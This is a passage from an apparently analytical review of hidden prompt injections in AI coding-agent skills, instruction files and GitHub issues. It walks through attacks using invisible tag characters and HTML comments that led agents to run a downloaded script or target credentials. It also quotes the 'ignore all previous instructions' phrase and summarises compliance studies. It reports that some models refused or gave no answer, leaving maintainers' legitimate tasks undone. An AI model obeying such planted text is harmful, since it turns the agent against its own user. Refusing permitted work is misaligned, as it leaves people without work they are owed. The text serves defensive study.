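To make the test more realistic, Rehberger then copied a skill about security best practices from OpenAI's curated collection. He left the visible text unchanged and added invisible instructions for the agent to open its reply with the same phrase and to download and run a script from his website. When Rehberger invoked the altered skill in Claude Code, the agent followed these instructions. The method also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

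Claude Code was set to approve commands automatically during the recorded demonstration. Without that setting, it would normally have asked before running the command, and the user would have had a chance to notice that a skill about good practice was downloading a program. So the demonstration shows that hidden text can lead to a command running on the user's machine if nobody has to approve it. It doesn't show how many users would have approved the command when asked. Rehberger doesn't report a success rate, and notes that the result depends heavily on the model.

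When Rehberger tried the attack again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. The attack had worked about a week earlier, so Anthropic appeared to have changed something, but Rehberger did not know whether this was a deliberate protection or an accident. Rehberger said researchers had reported the underlying behaviour to all the major model makers several times over the previous two years.

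The claude.ai website had no such protection for skills when Rehberger checked it at about the same time. If both products ran the same model, the change was probably in Claude Code's own software or instructions, and a skill that failed in one Anthropic product could still have worked in another. This is only a guess, because Rehberger does not say which models were involved. A refusal triggered by tag characters also might not extend to other hidden text, such as an HTML comment.

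Most of the hidden text in these tests was in the body of a skill. Rehberger also triggered tools through hidden text in the description, but found this less reliable and did not pursue it. Hidden text in descriptions could matter more in practice, because the agent loads every installed skill's description at startup.

### An HTML comment in a skill

The fourth demonstration, in *When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used an HTML comment rather than unusual characters. The comment, added to the end of an otherwise legitimate code-formatting skill, told the model to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys), read files containing credentials, and send data to an outside address.

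They gave the skill to two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, with a request to format some code. An attack counted as successful if the model's output named any of the three tools that the comment had asked for, whether or not a tool ran. The results were the same for both models:

| Skill and setting | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Clean skill | No attack | No attack |
| Skill with the hidden comment | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
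| Skill with the hidden comment, plus defences | No attack | No attack |

With the clean skill, both models asked for the code or the location of the file. When the skill included the comment, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved towards inspecting the environment variables, and GLM-4.5-Air named tools for inspecting them and for reading sensitive files. This is good evidence that the comment changed the models' plans. The comment was in ordinary letters, so neither model needed to decode it.

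Naming a tool falls far short of stealing a password. One of the three tools reads files, which a code formatter may well need to do, so its name alone is weak evidence of an attack. Wang and colleagues argue that a model has crossed a safety boundary once it proposes such a tool, because other software may treat the proposal as a decision. That is a fair reason to worry, but a real agent might have asked for permission or blocked the call. The test did not use a commercial agent, so no product vendor had anything to respond to, and the paper reports no contact with the makers of the two models.

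Two models and one task can establish that something is possible, but not much more. Wang and colleagues give a single yes or no for each combination and do not say how many runs it represents. If it was one run, a "yes" could come from a model that obeys almost every time or from one that obeys one time in five. A "no" is just as uncertain. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

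$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 95% after one run and about 26% after ten, and it takes 59 runs to get below 5%. The result also cannot be extended to other requests, because the comment might seem more or less relevant to a different task.

The same caution applies to the defence, which Wang and colleagues say "reliably prevented" the malicious outputs. They began the model's input with a short safety instruction to treat every skill as untrusted, not to read or send out sensitive data without the user's explicit permission, and to report any suspicious hidden instructions. Neither model then proposed any of the three tools, and both replied that they would ignore the suspicious text.

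The defended setting also included a second layer, which blocked access to sensitive files and environment variables when a tool ran. This layer probably contributed little to the result, because a proposed tool call would have counted as a successful attack even if the layer had then blocked it. But Wang and colleagues did not test the prompt without this layer. The prompt also warned the model about the same kind of text that the test contained, so it may not work as well against an attack that its author did not expect.

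The defence's effect on clean skills is also unknown. Wang and colleagues write that it works without breaking the user's task, but they did not report testing the clean skill with the defensive prompt. This gap is important because skills are meant to tell an agent how to do something, and an agent that distrusts every skill might ignore useful instructions or bother the user with warnings about harmless ones.

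Tests with more runs give a less tidy picture of written safety rules. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured attacks planted in repositories on several coding agents, with and without a package of skills and security rules:

| Agent and model | Attack success without the package | With the package |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% of 641 runs | 22.3% of 640 runs |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% of 640 runs | 16.3% of 320 runs |
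| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% of 610 runs | 4.0% of 274 runs |

The package made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. It may have helped the other two, but those comparisons were incomplete, and because the package added skills as well as rules, it is hard to tell which caused any improvement. The attacks and rules differed from those in *When Skills Lie*, so these figures do not contradict its result, but they make it doubtful that a paragraph of instructions will stop hidden text in every agent.

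### What had to be true for the hidden text to matter

The demonstrations used different files, products and measures of success, so their results cannot be ranked. They share several conditions, some of which have since changed.

| Condition | Evidence from the tests | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's view omits the text | Karliner found the characters invisible in GitHub's pull request approval | GitHub began to warn about hidden Unicode text in May 2025 |
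| The software passes the text to the model | Wang and colleagues gave their models the skill's raw text, including the comment | Claude Code removes some HTML comments from CLAUDE.md |
| The model reads the text as an instruction | One model in Windsurf did not; Claude models followed Rehberger's altered skill | Claude Code was refusing that skill by 10 February 2026 |
| Nobody stops the resulting action | Rehberger had automatic approval on; Karliner's script was visible in the finished page | This still depends on the user's settings and attention |

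An attack needs all of these conditions, so a defender only has to break one. But each change in the table is narrow. GitHub's warning does not help someone who reads a skill in another program, and it concerns Unicode characters, so an HTML comment would not trigger it. Claude Code may treat comments in a skill differently from comments in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code's refusals were observed behaviour, and Anthropic has not promised that they will continue.

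Almost any model can read an HTML comment, so an attack that uses one works only if the reviewer's view hides comments. An attack that uses tag characters depends instead on which model the user chose, because some models cannot interpret them.

What an agent is permitted to do matters in every case, and the controls on it are coarse. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* points out that a skill can declare which kinds of tool it uses, but not which files those tools may access. A skill with permission to read can read any file, including one that holds passwords. Asking the user before each command is safer than automatic approval, but HiddenLayer's result in Windsurf shows that a secret can leave the machine even with automatic execution off.

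Attackers now use the technique as well. In October 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported on a collection of 35,878 agent skills, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes malicious skills that use this technique.

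## Do models follow instructions that people cannot see?

The demonstrations on rules files and skills showed that a model can act on hidden text, but none reported a success rate. Two studies from 2026 measured how often models do so. One hid harmless instructions in invisible characters, and the other replayed real attacks from HTML comments. Their results range from zero for several models to 71.2% for one, largely because the studies measured different things.

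### Receiving, reading and obeying

Hidden text has an effect only if the characters reach the model, the model can recover the words they spell, and the model then does what the words ask:

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{receive}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If any factor is zero, nothing happens, and the overall rate does not reveal which factor was responsible.

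A model can read an HTML comment without decoding it, so a test with comments mostly tests whether the model follows the instruction. Text encoded in invisible characters is harder for a model to read. If a model ignores a message in tag characters, it may have declined to follow the message or failed to decode it, or software may have removed the characters before they reached the model.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested only whether planted text reaches the model. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool comes with a description, which the user approves once and the model receives on every later turn. Rashidi planted text in eight ways, and all eight texts reached the material that a client program passes to the model, with each of three server libraries. Only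 the text in tag characters was missing from the approval view. However, Rashidi simulated that view by deleting invisible characters, so this result follows from the set-up and is weak evidence about what real products show users.

The test did not use a language model, and Rashidi states that it does not measure "what a language model chooses to do". The paper says at one point that the model receives the "decoded" instruction, but the text that arrives is still a run of tag characters, which a model may or may not be able to turn back into words.

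### Trivia questions with a second, invisible answer

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves tested whether models would both read and obey hidden instructions. Each of the test's 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to reply with a word other than the correct answer. A response counted as compliance only if it contained that word and left out the correct answer.

The instructions came in two encodings. Tag characters need one invisible character per letter. The other encoding was a code made of zero-width characters, which needs eight per letter, so that a twelve-character instruction took up 96 invisible characters. Graves also varied how much the model knew:

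- no hint;
- a system prompt that named the invisible characters and said they encoded an instruction;
- a system prompt with the complete decoding rules;
- the complete rules again, but with hidden text that told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

Each model answered with and without a tool for running Python code. Including a control version with no hidden text, each round had 270 cases. Graves ran every condition at least three times on five models and graded 8,308 outputs. The table gives compliance rates averaged over both encodings and all four hint levels.

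| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the model could use it to write a short program that decoded the characters, and compliant responses typically contained such a program. Without the tool, the model had to recognize the message directly.

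Graves also ranks the models "with tools on", giving Sonnet 47.4% and Opus 30.1%, which contradicts the table. The ranking's figures are close to the midpoints between the table's two columns, so they probably combine runs with and without the tool.

The grading was imperfect too. On control questions, which had no hidden text, the models' accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%, and Haiku's fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool. Graves attributes the drop to wordy answers that the automatic grader failed to match. The grader could have missed some compliant answers for the same reason.

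### How much of this was obedience?

With neither hints nor the tool, compliance was at most 1.1% for every model. With the tool but no hints, it was between 0% and 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. The averages in the table don't show this difference. Assuming that each combination of encoding and hint had about the same number of runs, Sonnet's 71.2% implies a rate above 90% in the runs with hints, because the runs without hints could have contributed so little.

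Graves therefore interprets the hinted runs as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted runs as a measure of how readily they act on invisible text unprompted. This seems right, because a system prompt that announces a hidden instruction and explains how to decode it comes close to asking the model to follow it. Someone who can only add text to a file does not normally control the system prompt, and a reviewer could see a hint placed in the visible part of the file.

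The low unhinted rates are reassuring, but they are hard to reconcile with the altered skill from the previous section. Claude Code followed the tag characters in that skill, though Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red mentions no decoding hint. The model may have been better at reading them, or the successful recording may have been one of several attempts. The location of the text could also matter, because a hidden instruction in a trivia question competes with the visible question, while in a skill it is one more item in a list of things to do. If location explains much of the difference, Graves's unhinted rates underestimate the risk in instruction files.

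### Differences between models and encodings

With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions in the zero-width code but almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus followed all the instructions in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in the zero-width code. Claude Sonnet often followed both.

Graves concludes that OpenAI's models decode the zero-width code while Anthropic's do better with tag characters. Claude Haiku doesn't fit this pattern. Across runs with and without the tool, it followed 27.5% of the instructions in the zero-width code and 22.5% of those in tag characters. Since the tests covered only five models from two companies, the safer conclusion is that the encoding matters a great deal and that its effect varies by model.

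GPT-5.2 failed on tag characters even with the full decoding rules and a way to run code. Graves suggests a difference in tokenizers or training data, but did not test this. The characters may also never have reached the model. Li and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT filters out some invisible characters, though Graves used OpenAI's programming interface, where the same filter may not apply. Either explanation would account for the near-zero rate.

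The command to ignore all previous instructions had mixed effects. Compared with the plainly worded requests, it lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have strengthened Sonnet's tendency to follow instructions. However, every run with this wording included the full decoding rules, while some of the plainly worded runs included no hint at all, and this difference alone could explain Sonnet's increase. The decreases for Opus and GPT-5.2 are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra help. Both models may have been trained to resist this well-known attack phrase.

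All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Code's response to Rehberger's skill changed within about a week in February 2026. The rates in the table therefore should not be applied to current models. The best evidence for models from late 2026 concerns HTML comments.

### Replaying 43 real attacks

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks that they had found hidden in HTML comments in public bug reports and pull requests on GitHub. They gave the model under test the title and raw text of each report or pull request, with a short system prompt telling it to act as the kind of agent the attack targeted. Depending on the attack, its role was to sort new reports, review code, work inside an automated build or write code.

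The model could ask to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. These tools were mock-ups, so the software only recorded each request. Nakibly and Babo ran every attack twice on each of five models, once with the comment in place and once with it removed, for 430 runs in total. Each count in the table is out of 43 responses.

| Model | Complied | No answer | Pointed out the attack | No answer after comments were removed |
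|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with 19% of the attacks, seven of them fully and one partly. It followed four of the eight attacks meant to forge an agent's verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets, but none of the 16 meant to make the agent do some other job. Seven of its eight failures were among the 17 attacks aimed at agents that sort new reports, a failure rate of 41%. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are the natural choice for a job that runs on every new report, so the weakest model in the test may be typical of the agents that outsiders can reach most easily.

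The other four models resisted in different ways. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet often did the legitimate task and warned about the injection. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly ignored the hidden text without mentioning it, which is safe but leaves the maintainer unaware of the attack. Claude Opus gave no answer in about half of its runs, which blocked the attack but also left the maintainer's task undone.

Some refusals were unrelated to the hidden text. With the comments removed, Opus still returned no answer for six items and Sonnet for four, apparently because of the visible text. Refusals could be more disruptive in an instruction file than in a bug report. A bad bug report stops an agent from handling that one report, but a line in AGENTS.md is part of every session, so a model that refuses to continue when it finds the line might not work on the project at all until someone removes it.

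### What the stripped runs and the zeros can establish

No model complied once the comments were removed. Nakibly and Babo take this as confirmation that filtering out comments works against these attacks, though the result was expected, since a model cannot obey an instruction it does not receive. The runs without comments were more useful as a control. If a model took the same action with and without the comment, they did not count it as compliance. This kept ordinary steps, such as listing a folder, from inflating the compliance rate. Removing every comment may not be practical for a project, since many comments have legitimate uses.

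GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the five models tested, also classified each response. Nakibly and Babo then checked every response it had classified as compliant and searched the rest for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels. That search should have caught most failures the judge missed, though perhaps not subtle ones.

The zeros are less certain than they seem. By the formula in the previous section, zero successes in 43 independent runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. These runs were not fully independent, because eleven of the attacks were the same bait report, which one account filed in different repositories. Each model also responded to each attack only once, so an attack that works occasionally could easily have failed here.

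Stopping the test after a single response also cuts off any attack that needs several steps. A real agent might inspect a file, see the result and only then do something harmful, or it might stop to ask for approval. The system prompts approximated those that the targeted projects use. Nine attacks had since disappeared or changed, so Nakibly and Babo reconstructed their text from the title and the hidden comment, and the model did not see the original report around it. They present the results as evidence that the attacks are more than theoretical, but do not claim to predict how often the attacks succeed in practice.

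### Can the hiding itself warn the model?

The markup around a comment may make a model less likely to follow instructions inside it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 100 real injections from web pages by giving 13 models each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. The suggested reason is that plain text drops the markup that shows where something was hidden, so the injection looks like ordinary page text.

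The length of HTML pages can explain some of this difference. The page did not fit into the model's context in 20.3% of the HTML runs, so those runs failed, and a model that produces no usable summary cannot follow an injection. But these failures cannot account for all of the difference, because compliance was also 1.1% for snapshots, a shorter format that keeps some of the page's structure, and only 3.5% of those runs failed.

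Small models were again the most susceptible, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. An agent that warns about an instruction in its reply may therefore still have followed it.

The format in which an agent reads a file can therefore affect whether it obeys hidden instructions. An agent that loads raw Markdown also receives the comment marks, which the model could treat as suspicious. A model that has learned to recognize tag characters might treat them the same way, which would fit Claude Code's later refusals. In an instruction file, though, the model could equally take a comment for a maintainer's note to the agent.

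### Why the two results do not share a scale

The 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and the 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna do not show that invisible characters are more dangerous than comments, because the tests differed in other ways. In most of Graves's runs, the model had help reading the invisible characters, and the hidden instruction was to give a harmless wrong answer. The attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed needed no decoding, but they were attempts to obtain things such as access credentials. A model that has learned to protect credentials could refuse those requests and still follow an instruction to give a wrong trivia answer.

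The tools also had different roles. Running code helped the model read the message in the trivia test, but in the replay a tool call was the harmful act, so a model could understand the message and still pass by not calling the tool.

The averages also measure different things. Graves chose the mix of hints, and leaving out the runs with full decoding rules would lower every model's average. Nakibly and Babo's rate depends on which attacks people posted on GitHub. Those attackers had not tuned their text to the five models in the replay, and a better attack might succeed more often. Neither percentage is the probability that a given hidden line will work in a given agent.

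### What a test on instruction files would have to add

Neither study placed hidden text in an instruction file, and Nakibly and Babo explicitly exclude such files from their study. This omission matters because models give instruction files more weight than a bug report.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so the model has to decide which of them are bad. The researchers added malicious lines in plain, readable text to 23 skills. Some of these lines, such as one telling the agent to back up files to an outside server, could be legitimate in the right setting. With no policy stating whether they were allowed, agents followed these ambiguous lines in 41% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% with Gemini 3 Flash, and the rates for the other models fell in between.

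Lines that no agent should follow, such as an order to delete all files, succeeded less often with some models, with rates ranging from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. These rates are far above the zeros in the replay. However, *Skill-Inject* tested older models and used different attacks, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from putting the text in a skill.

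*Skill-Inject* included a policy in the system prompt that either permitted or forbade the ambiguous action, and both conditions would be worth copying. Carrying out the line is correct under the permissive policy and a security failure under the prohibition. The prohibition generally reduced harmful actions but did not eliminate them, while some models carried out the line less often even when the policy allowed it. A test without the permissive condition would count that excessive caution as a success.

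A test also needs a baseline for how often agents follow the same kind of line when it is visible. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions from real instruction files against the commits that agents then made. The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, since agents followed more than half of the instructions every time and many of the others never. These figures are rough because the study used automatically written scripts to check compliance, and in a sample of 94, only 71.3% of the scripts tested the instruction correctly.

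Other estimates are higher. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that the instructions in such files are "well followed", and Xu and Wu found that agents followed outdated ones about 90% of the time. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a tool called ContextCov measured 67.0% compliance when the rules from AGENTS.md were only in the prompt. So if agents obeyed a hidden line in 60% of runs, hiding it might have made no difference, or it might have reduced the attacker's successes by a third.

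A useful experiment would start with a harmless instruction, such as asking the agent to end its reply with a particular word, and vary only how the file presents it:

| Version of the instruction file | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Without the line | How often the agent does this anyway |
| With the line in plain view | Ordinary obedience to the file |
| With the line in an HTML comment | The effect of the comment marks |
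| With the line in tag characters | The combined effect of decoding and invisibility |
| With the line in tag characters, and a request to write out any hidden text | Whether the model can read it |

The researchers would have to record the exact text that reached the model, because some agent software removes comments before passing the file on. Otherwise they might conclude that the model resisted an instruction it never received. They could then repeat the comparison with a harmful request in a sandbox, to test whether the model rejects hidden instructions because they are harmful or because they are hidden. In both cases they would need to count how often the agent still finished the user's task.

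A test would also have to vary where the line is placed. Schmotz and colleagues found that the position of a malicious line within a skill affected the result much more than the user's task did. Adding a sentence to the skill's description as well raised the average success rate by 11 or 14 percentage points (the paper's text and table differ). Rehberger had found descriptions less reliable for triggering tools, but that test used the description alone. Session length may matter as well. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an exploratory result by McMillan, from 1,650 Claude Code sessions, that the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. A hidden line that works in the first reply might therefore lose its influence later in the session, and a test that stops after one response would not detect the change.

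## How often is hidden text for agents found in practice, and who writes it?

The danger of hidden text depends on how much of it agents encounter, as well as on how they respond. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents, and attacks made up the smallest part of what they found. The search covered 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests that a project tracks in public), pull requests and comments, as well as the README files of the two million repositories with the most stars. The 43 attacks they replayed came from this search.

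### A count across 143 million items

Two thirds of the study's material came from a complete crawl of the issues and pull requests that people and programs created on GitHub between 1 June and 30 September 2026. The rest, including all the comments, came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025. GH Archive now has large gaps, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl. The study therefore probably missed most hidden text in comments.

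After excluding the routine markers that bots leave, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4.9 million items (3.4%). Automated screening and a manual review narrowed these to 2,281 items, in 435 repositories, whose hidden text was meant for AI agents. That is 16 per million of all items, or about one in every 2,100 items with hidden text.

The GitHub rate is close to the roughly 13 injections per million pages that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found on the open web. Nakibly and Babo also cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of résumés, several hundred times the GitHub rate. Job applicants have an obvious reason to influence the software that reads their résumés, so motive probably affects these rates more than the ease of hiding text does.

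### Defining an attack by its victim

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to turn someone else's agent against the person or project the agent works for, whoever wrote it. Under this definition, a project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring its software, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. A maintainer can also be the attacker. The lead developer of one project hid a line in its README telling any language model that read the page to make a financial purchase, which would have harmed the project's own visitors.

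Applying the rule still takes judgement. The count excludes owners who attacked their own agents as a test, and 11 harmless probes that announced themselves as tests. It includes six texts that tried to send data to services popular with security researchers, because those services can also receive real secrets. Some of the writers may have been researchers seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws. The typical account was 2.8 years old when it posted an attack, so most were not throwaway accounts. The count of 43 is best read as the number of texts that would have worked against the agent's owner if the agent had obeyed.

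### The four uses

| Use | Findings | Repositories | Where most of them were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 178 | Issues and comments on issues |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 156 | Pull requests |
| Defensive notices | 345 | 96 | Pull requests |
| Attacks | 43 | 32 | Issues |

Some repositories appear in more than one row. The table also leaves out READMEs. In those files, 80 repositories had text that steers what an agent writes, 23 had defensive notices and 4 had attacks.

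In the largest group, hidden comments work as a shared notepad for a project's agents. In one project, for example, several agents take tasks from the same list of issues. Before starting a task, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest comment takes the task. People following the discussion don't need to see these comments. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of the texts in this group, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. An AI model reads the comment as an instruction in 986 cases, and a script reads it in the other 533, for instance to pass an issue to a particular agent. Most of these projects are tiny, and the median repository has one star. The five largest users account for 56% of the findings.

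About 40% of the text that steers an agent's writing sets the language, tone or format for a team's AI reviewer, and 43 of the 374 findings ask for a review in Japanese. Around 6% is promotional. One project asks every agent to add the project's header to any source file it creates, even in other people's projects. That seems close to an attack under the study's definition, because the agent's user gains nothing from the advertisement.

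Projects mostly use defensive notices to tell outside agents what to leave alone. For example, OpenHands, a group of projects that build coding agents, has a section in its pull request form where a person vouches for the testing, and a hidden note tells AI agents not to edit that section. Other notices ask an agent to identify itself, and about 4% are traps, such as a request to put robot emojis in the title. GitHub copies a project's form into each new pull request, so the account that posts a notice often belongs to a contributor who didn't write it. Three projects (OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa) wrote 69% of the defensive text in the crawl.

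Attacks made up 2% of the findings, or about one in 3.3 million items. Most were attempts to steal an agent's secrets or use it for some other job, and the rest were attempts to forge its verdict. In one of the milder cases, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player hid instructions in a request, telling the agent to make the new command also give that player a million points and to keep this secret during review. The instructions were in plain English and needed no technical trick.

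The attackers chose their targets with some care. Just over half of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so their authors had evidently read the project's setup. However, 11 of the 43 attacks are copies of a bait issue that one account posted in its own repositories. If attacks that one author filed on the same day for the same goal are counted as one attempt, 28 attempts remain. Percentages based on so few cases could easily change with another year of data.

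### Comments, not exotic characters

Security demonstrations have concentrated on invisible characters, as in the tests by Karliner and Rehberger. The READMEs give a different picture of everyday use:

| Technique | READMEs that contain it | READMEs where it carries text for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | 88,983 | 105 |
| Styling that hides elements | 14,275 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode characters | 1,777 | 1 |
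| White text in formulas | 29 | 0 |

Nakibly and Babo decoded every case of invisible Unicode by hand. Nearly all were legitimate, such as emoji, flags, Persian and Arabic spelling, and leftovers from copying and pasting. Most of the messages they could decode were demonstrations in repositories about AI security. Only one README contained a hidden message meant for the agents that read it. The message, written in tag characters, was a request for language models to praise every commit by a certain contributor, call the repository's author by an honorific title, and keep these instructions confidential.

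An HTML comment is the easier way to hide text for most purposes, because it needs no special characters and so many projects use comments that another one doesn't stand out.

The study is weaker evidence about which hiding techniques attackers prefer. In issues, pull requests and comments, Nakibly and Babo searched only for HTML comments, so all 2,281 findings there use that technique. They argue from the README results that this search missed little. But maintainers write READMEs, while outsiders wrote most of the attacks in issues. Unlike a maintainer coordinating agents, an attacker who expects a maintainer to look at the source has a reason to use invisible characters. Nakibly and Babo found that invisible Unicode is rare in popular READMEs, but they did not measure how often it appears in issues.

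Sampling popular projects could also have biased the README results if attackers prefer obscure repositories. Nakibly and Babo therefore checked 250,000 READMEs from repositories that were about a week old or less in October 2026, with no minimum number of stars. They found no attacks, and none of the 587 passages with invisible Unicode contained an injection.

### Growth and persistence

The complete crawl covers four months, which is long enough to show a change but too short to extrapolate from. The last column of the table excludes cases where projects coordinate their own agents.

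| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | Findings | Findings per million | Per million, other three uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 133 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| July | 22.0 million | 202 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| August | 24.8 million | 364 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| September | 29.4 million | 452 | 15.4 | 5.3 |

The overall rate more than doubled, and because GitHub was also growing, the number of findings grew 3.4-fold. Nearly all of the lasting increase came from projects coordinating their own agents. The rate of this use grew fivefold, and the number of projects doing it each month went from 11 to 69. The other uses rose in August, mainly because of defensive notices and reviewer settings, but returned to their June rate by September.

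The number of attacks in the crawl did not increase from June to September. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and the eleven bait issues account for most of June's total. With so few cases, a real rise or fall could go unnoticed.

Hidden attacks usually stay up once someone posts them. On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo fetched all 43 again and found 34 with their hidden text intact, one edited and eight deleted. The account behind the bait issues had deleted seven of the eight, so only one targeted project had taken an attack down. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, which leaves the text in place.

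How much this matters depends on the agent. An agent that sorts new reports reads an issue within minutes, so any harm is done long before November. A coding agent that searches old issues for background could still read the text months later. Text that lasted as long in an instruction file would be more serious, because agents load the file at the start of each session.

### What exists for instruction files

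The study did not cover agent instruction files, and its rates do not transfer to them. In pull requests, it checked only the titles and descriptions, so it would have missed hidden text in a change to AGENTS.md. The READMEs are the nearest comparison because maintainers write them too, but the maintainers' own agents also read instruction files, and those agents were the most common target of the attacks in issues. Benign hidden text for agents may also be more common in instruction files, since the whole file is written for an agent.

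*The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026) reports that *World of Code*, a research archive of public repositories, held 134,810 versions of AGENTS.md and 888,177 of Claude Code's configuration files by April 2026. No one appears to have published a count of hidden text across these files. The available evidence is a few scans of skill collections and reports of individual attacks.

In February 2026, Rehberger scanned OpenAI's skills and the public hub for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The scans found some invisible characters, but according to Embrace The Red there was "nothing that screams malicious" and no sequence that spelled out instructions. Most were ordinary emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners. Rehberger did not publish a count of the files or characters. The scanner looked only for unusual characters, not for HTML comments, which carry nearly all the hidden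 text for agents in READMEs.

In a smaller scan in May 2026, Longshore (*The Unicode Layer Your Validator Can't See*) checked 4,776 files in a marketplace of Claude Code plugins. None contained tag characters or bidirectional controls. The only zero-width characters were eight in one file, where a contributor had used them to fix how a code example displayed.

A clean scan of 4,776 files is limited evidence. By the formula given earlier for zero successes, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600, and that bound assumes a random sample, which these files were not. Among popular READMEs, one in two million used invisible characters to address an agent. If the rate among skills were similar, a scan of a few thousand files would almost certainly find nothing, and it would probably still find nothing if the rate were a hundred times higher.

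Larger scans of skills do not count hidden characters separately. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, examined 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed 76 as malicious. Their scanner reported prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, the OpenClaw hub, and in none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. That category includes both instructions disguised with Unicode or other tricks and visible lines telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, so hidden text could make up most of the 2.6% or almost none of it. Two of the malicious skills made the agent insert "unicode contraband" into all of its messages, but that concerns the agent's output rather than text a reviewer would miss in the skill.

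ClawHub had grown to 67,478 skills by the end of May, when Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, released a dataset covering all but 25 of them. A scanner that searches for known patterns found prompt-injection instructions in 433, or 0.6%. Again, this count includes instructions in plain view. The scanner used different rules from Snyk's and the collection had changed, so the four-fold difference from Snyk's 2.6% doesn't necessarily mean that the hub became safer. Koc and colleagues suggest that people could later label a sample of the skills for several things, including evidence of hidden instructions, which would provide some of the missing data on how common hidden text is.

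Attackers do use hidden text, even if rarely. VirusTotal's October 2026 report describes malicious skills that hide instructions from reviewers. Earlier that year, in May, the security company Socket reported a campaign called TrapDoor. According to Longshore, Socket's advisory described invisible characters that carried instructions into text that language models read. The Hacker News (2026) lists the campaign's packages on npm and Crates.io, the public registries for JavaScript and Rust code. Many of the packages have names that suggest tools for cryptocurrency developers.

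Longshore calls the hidden characters tag characters, but this description is second-hand, and they may have been zero-width characters. The difference would affect which models could read the instructions. The campaign shows that real attackers consider hidden instructions worth adding to ordinary malware. The length of the package list doesn't indicate how many agents read or followed the instructions.

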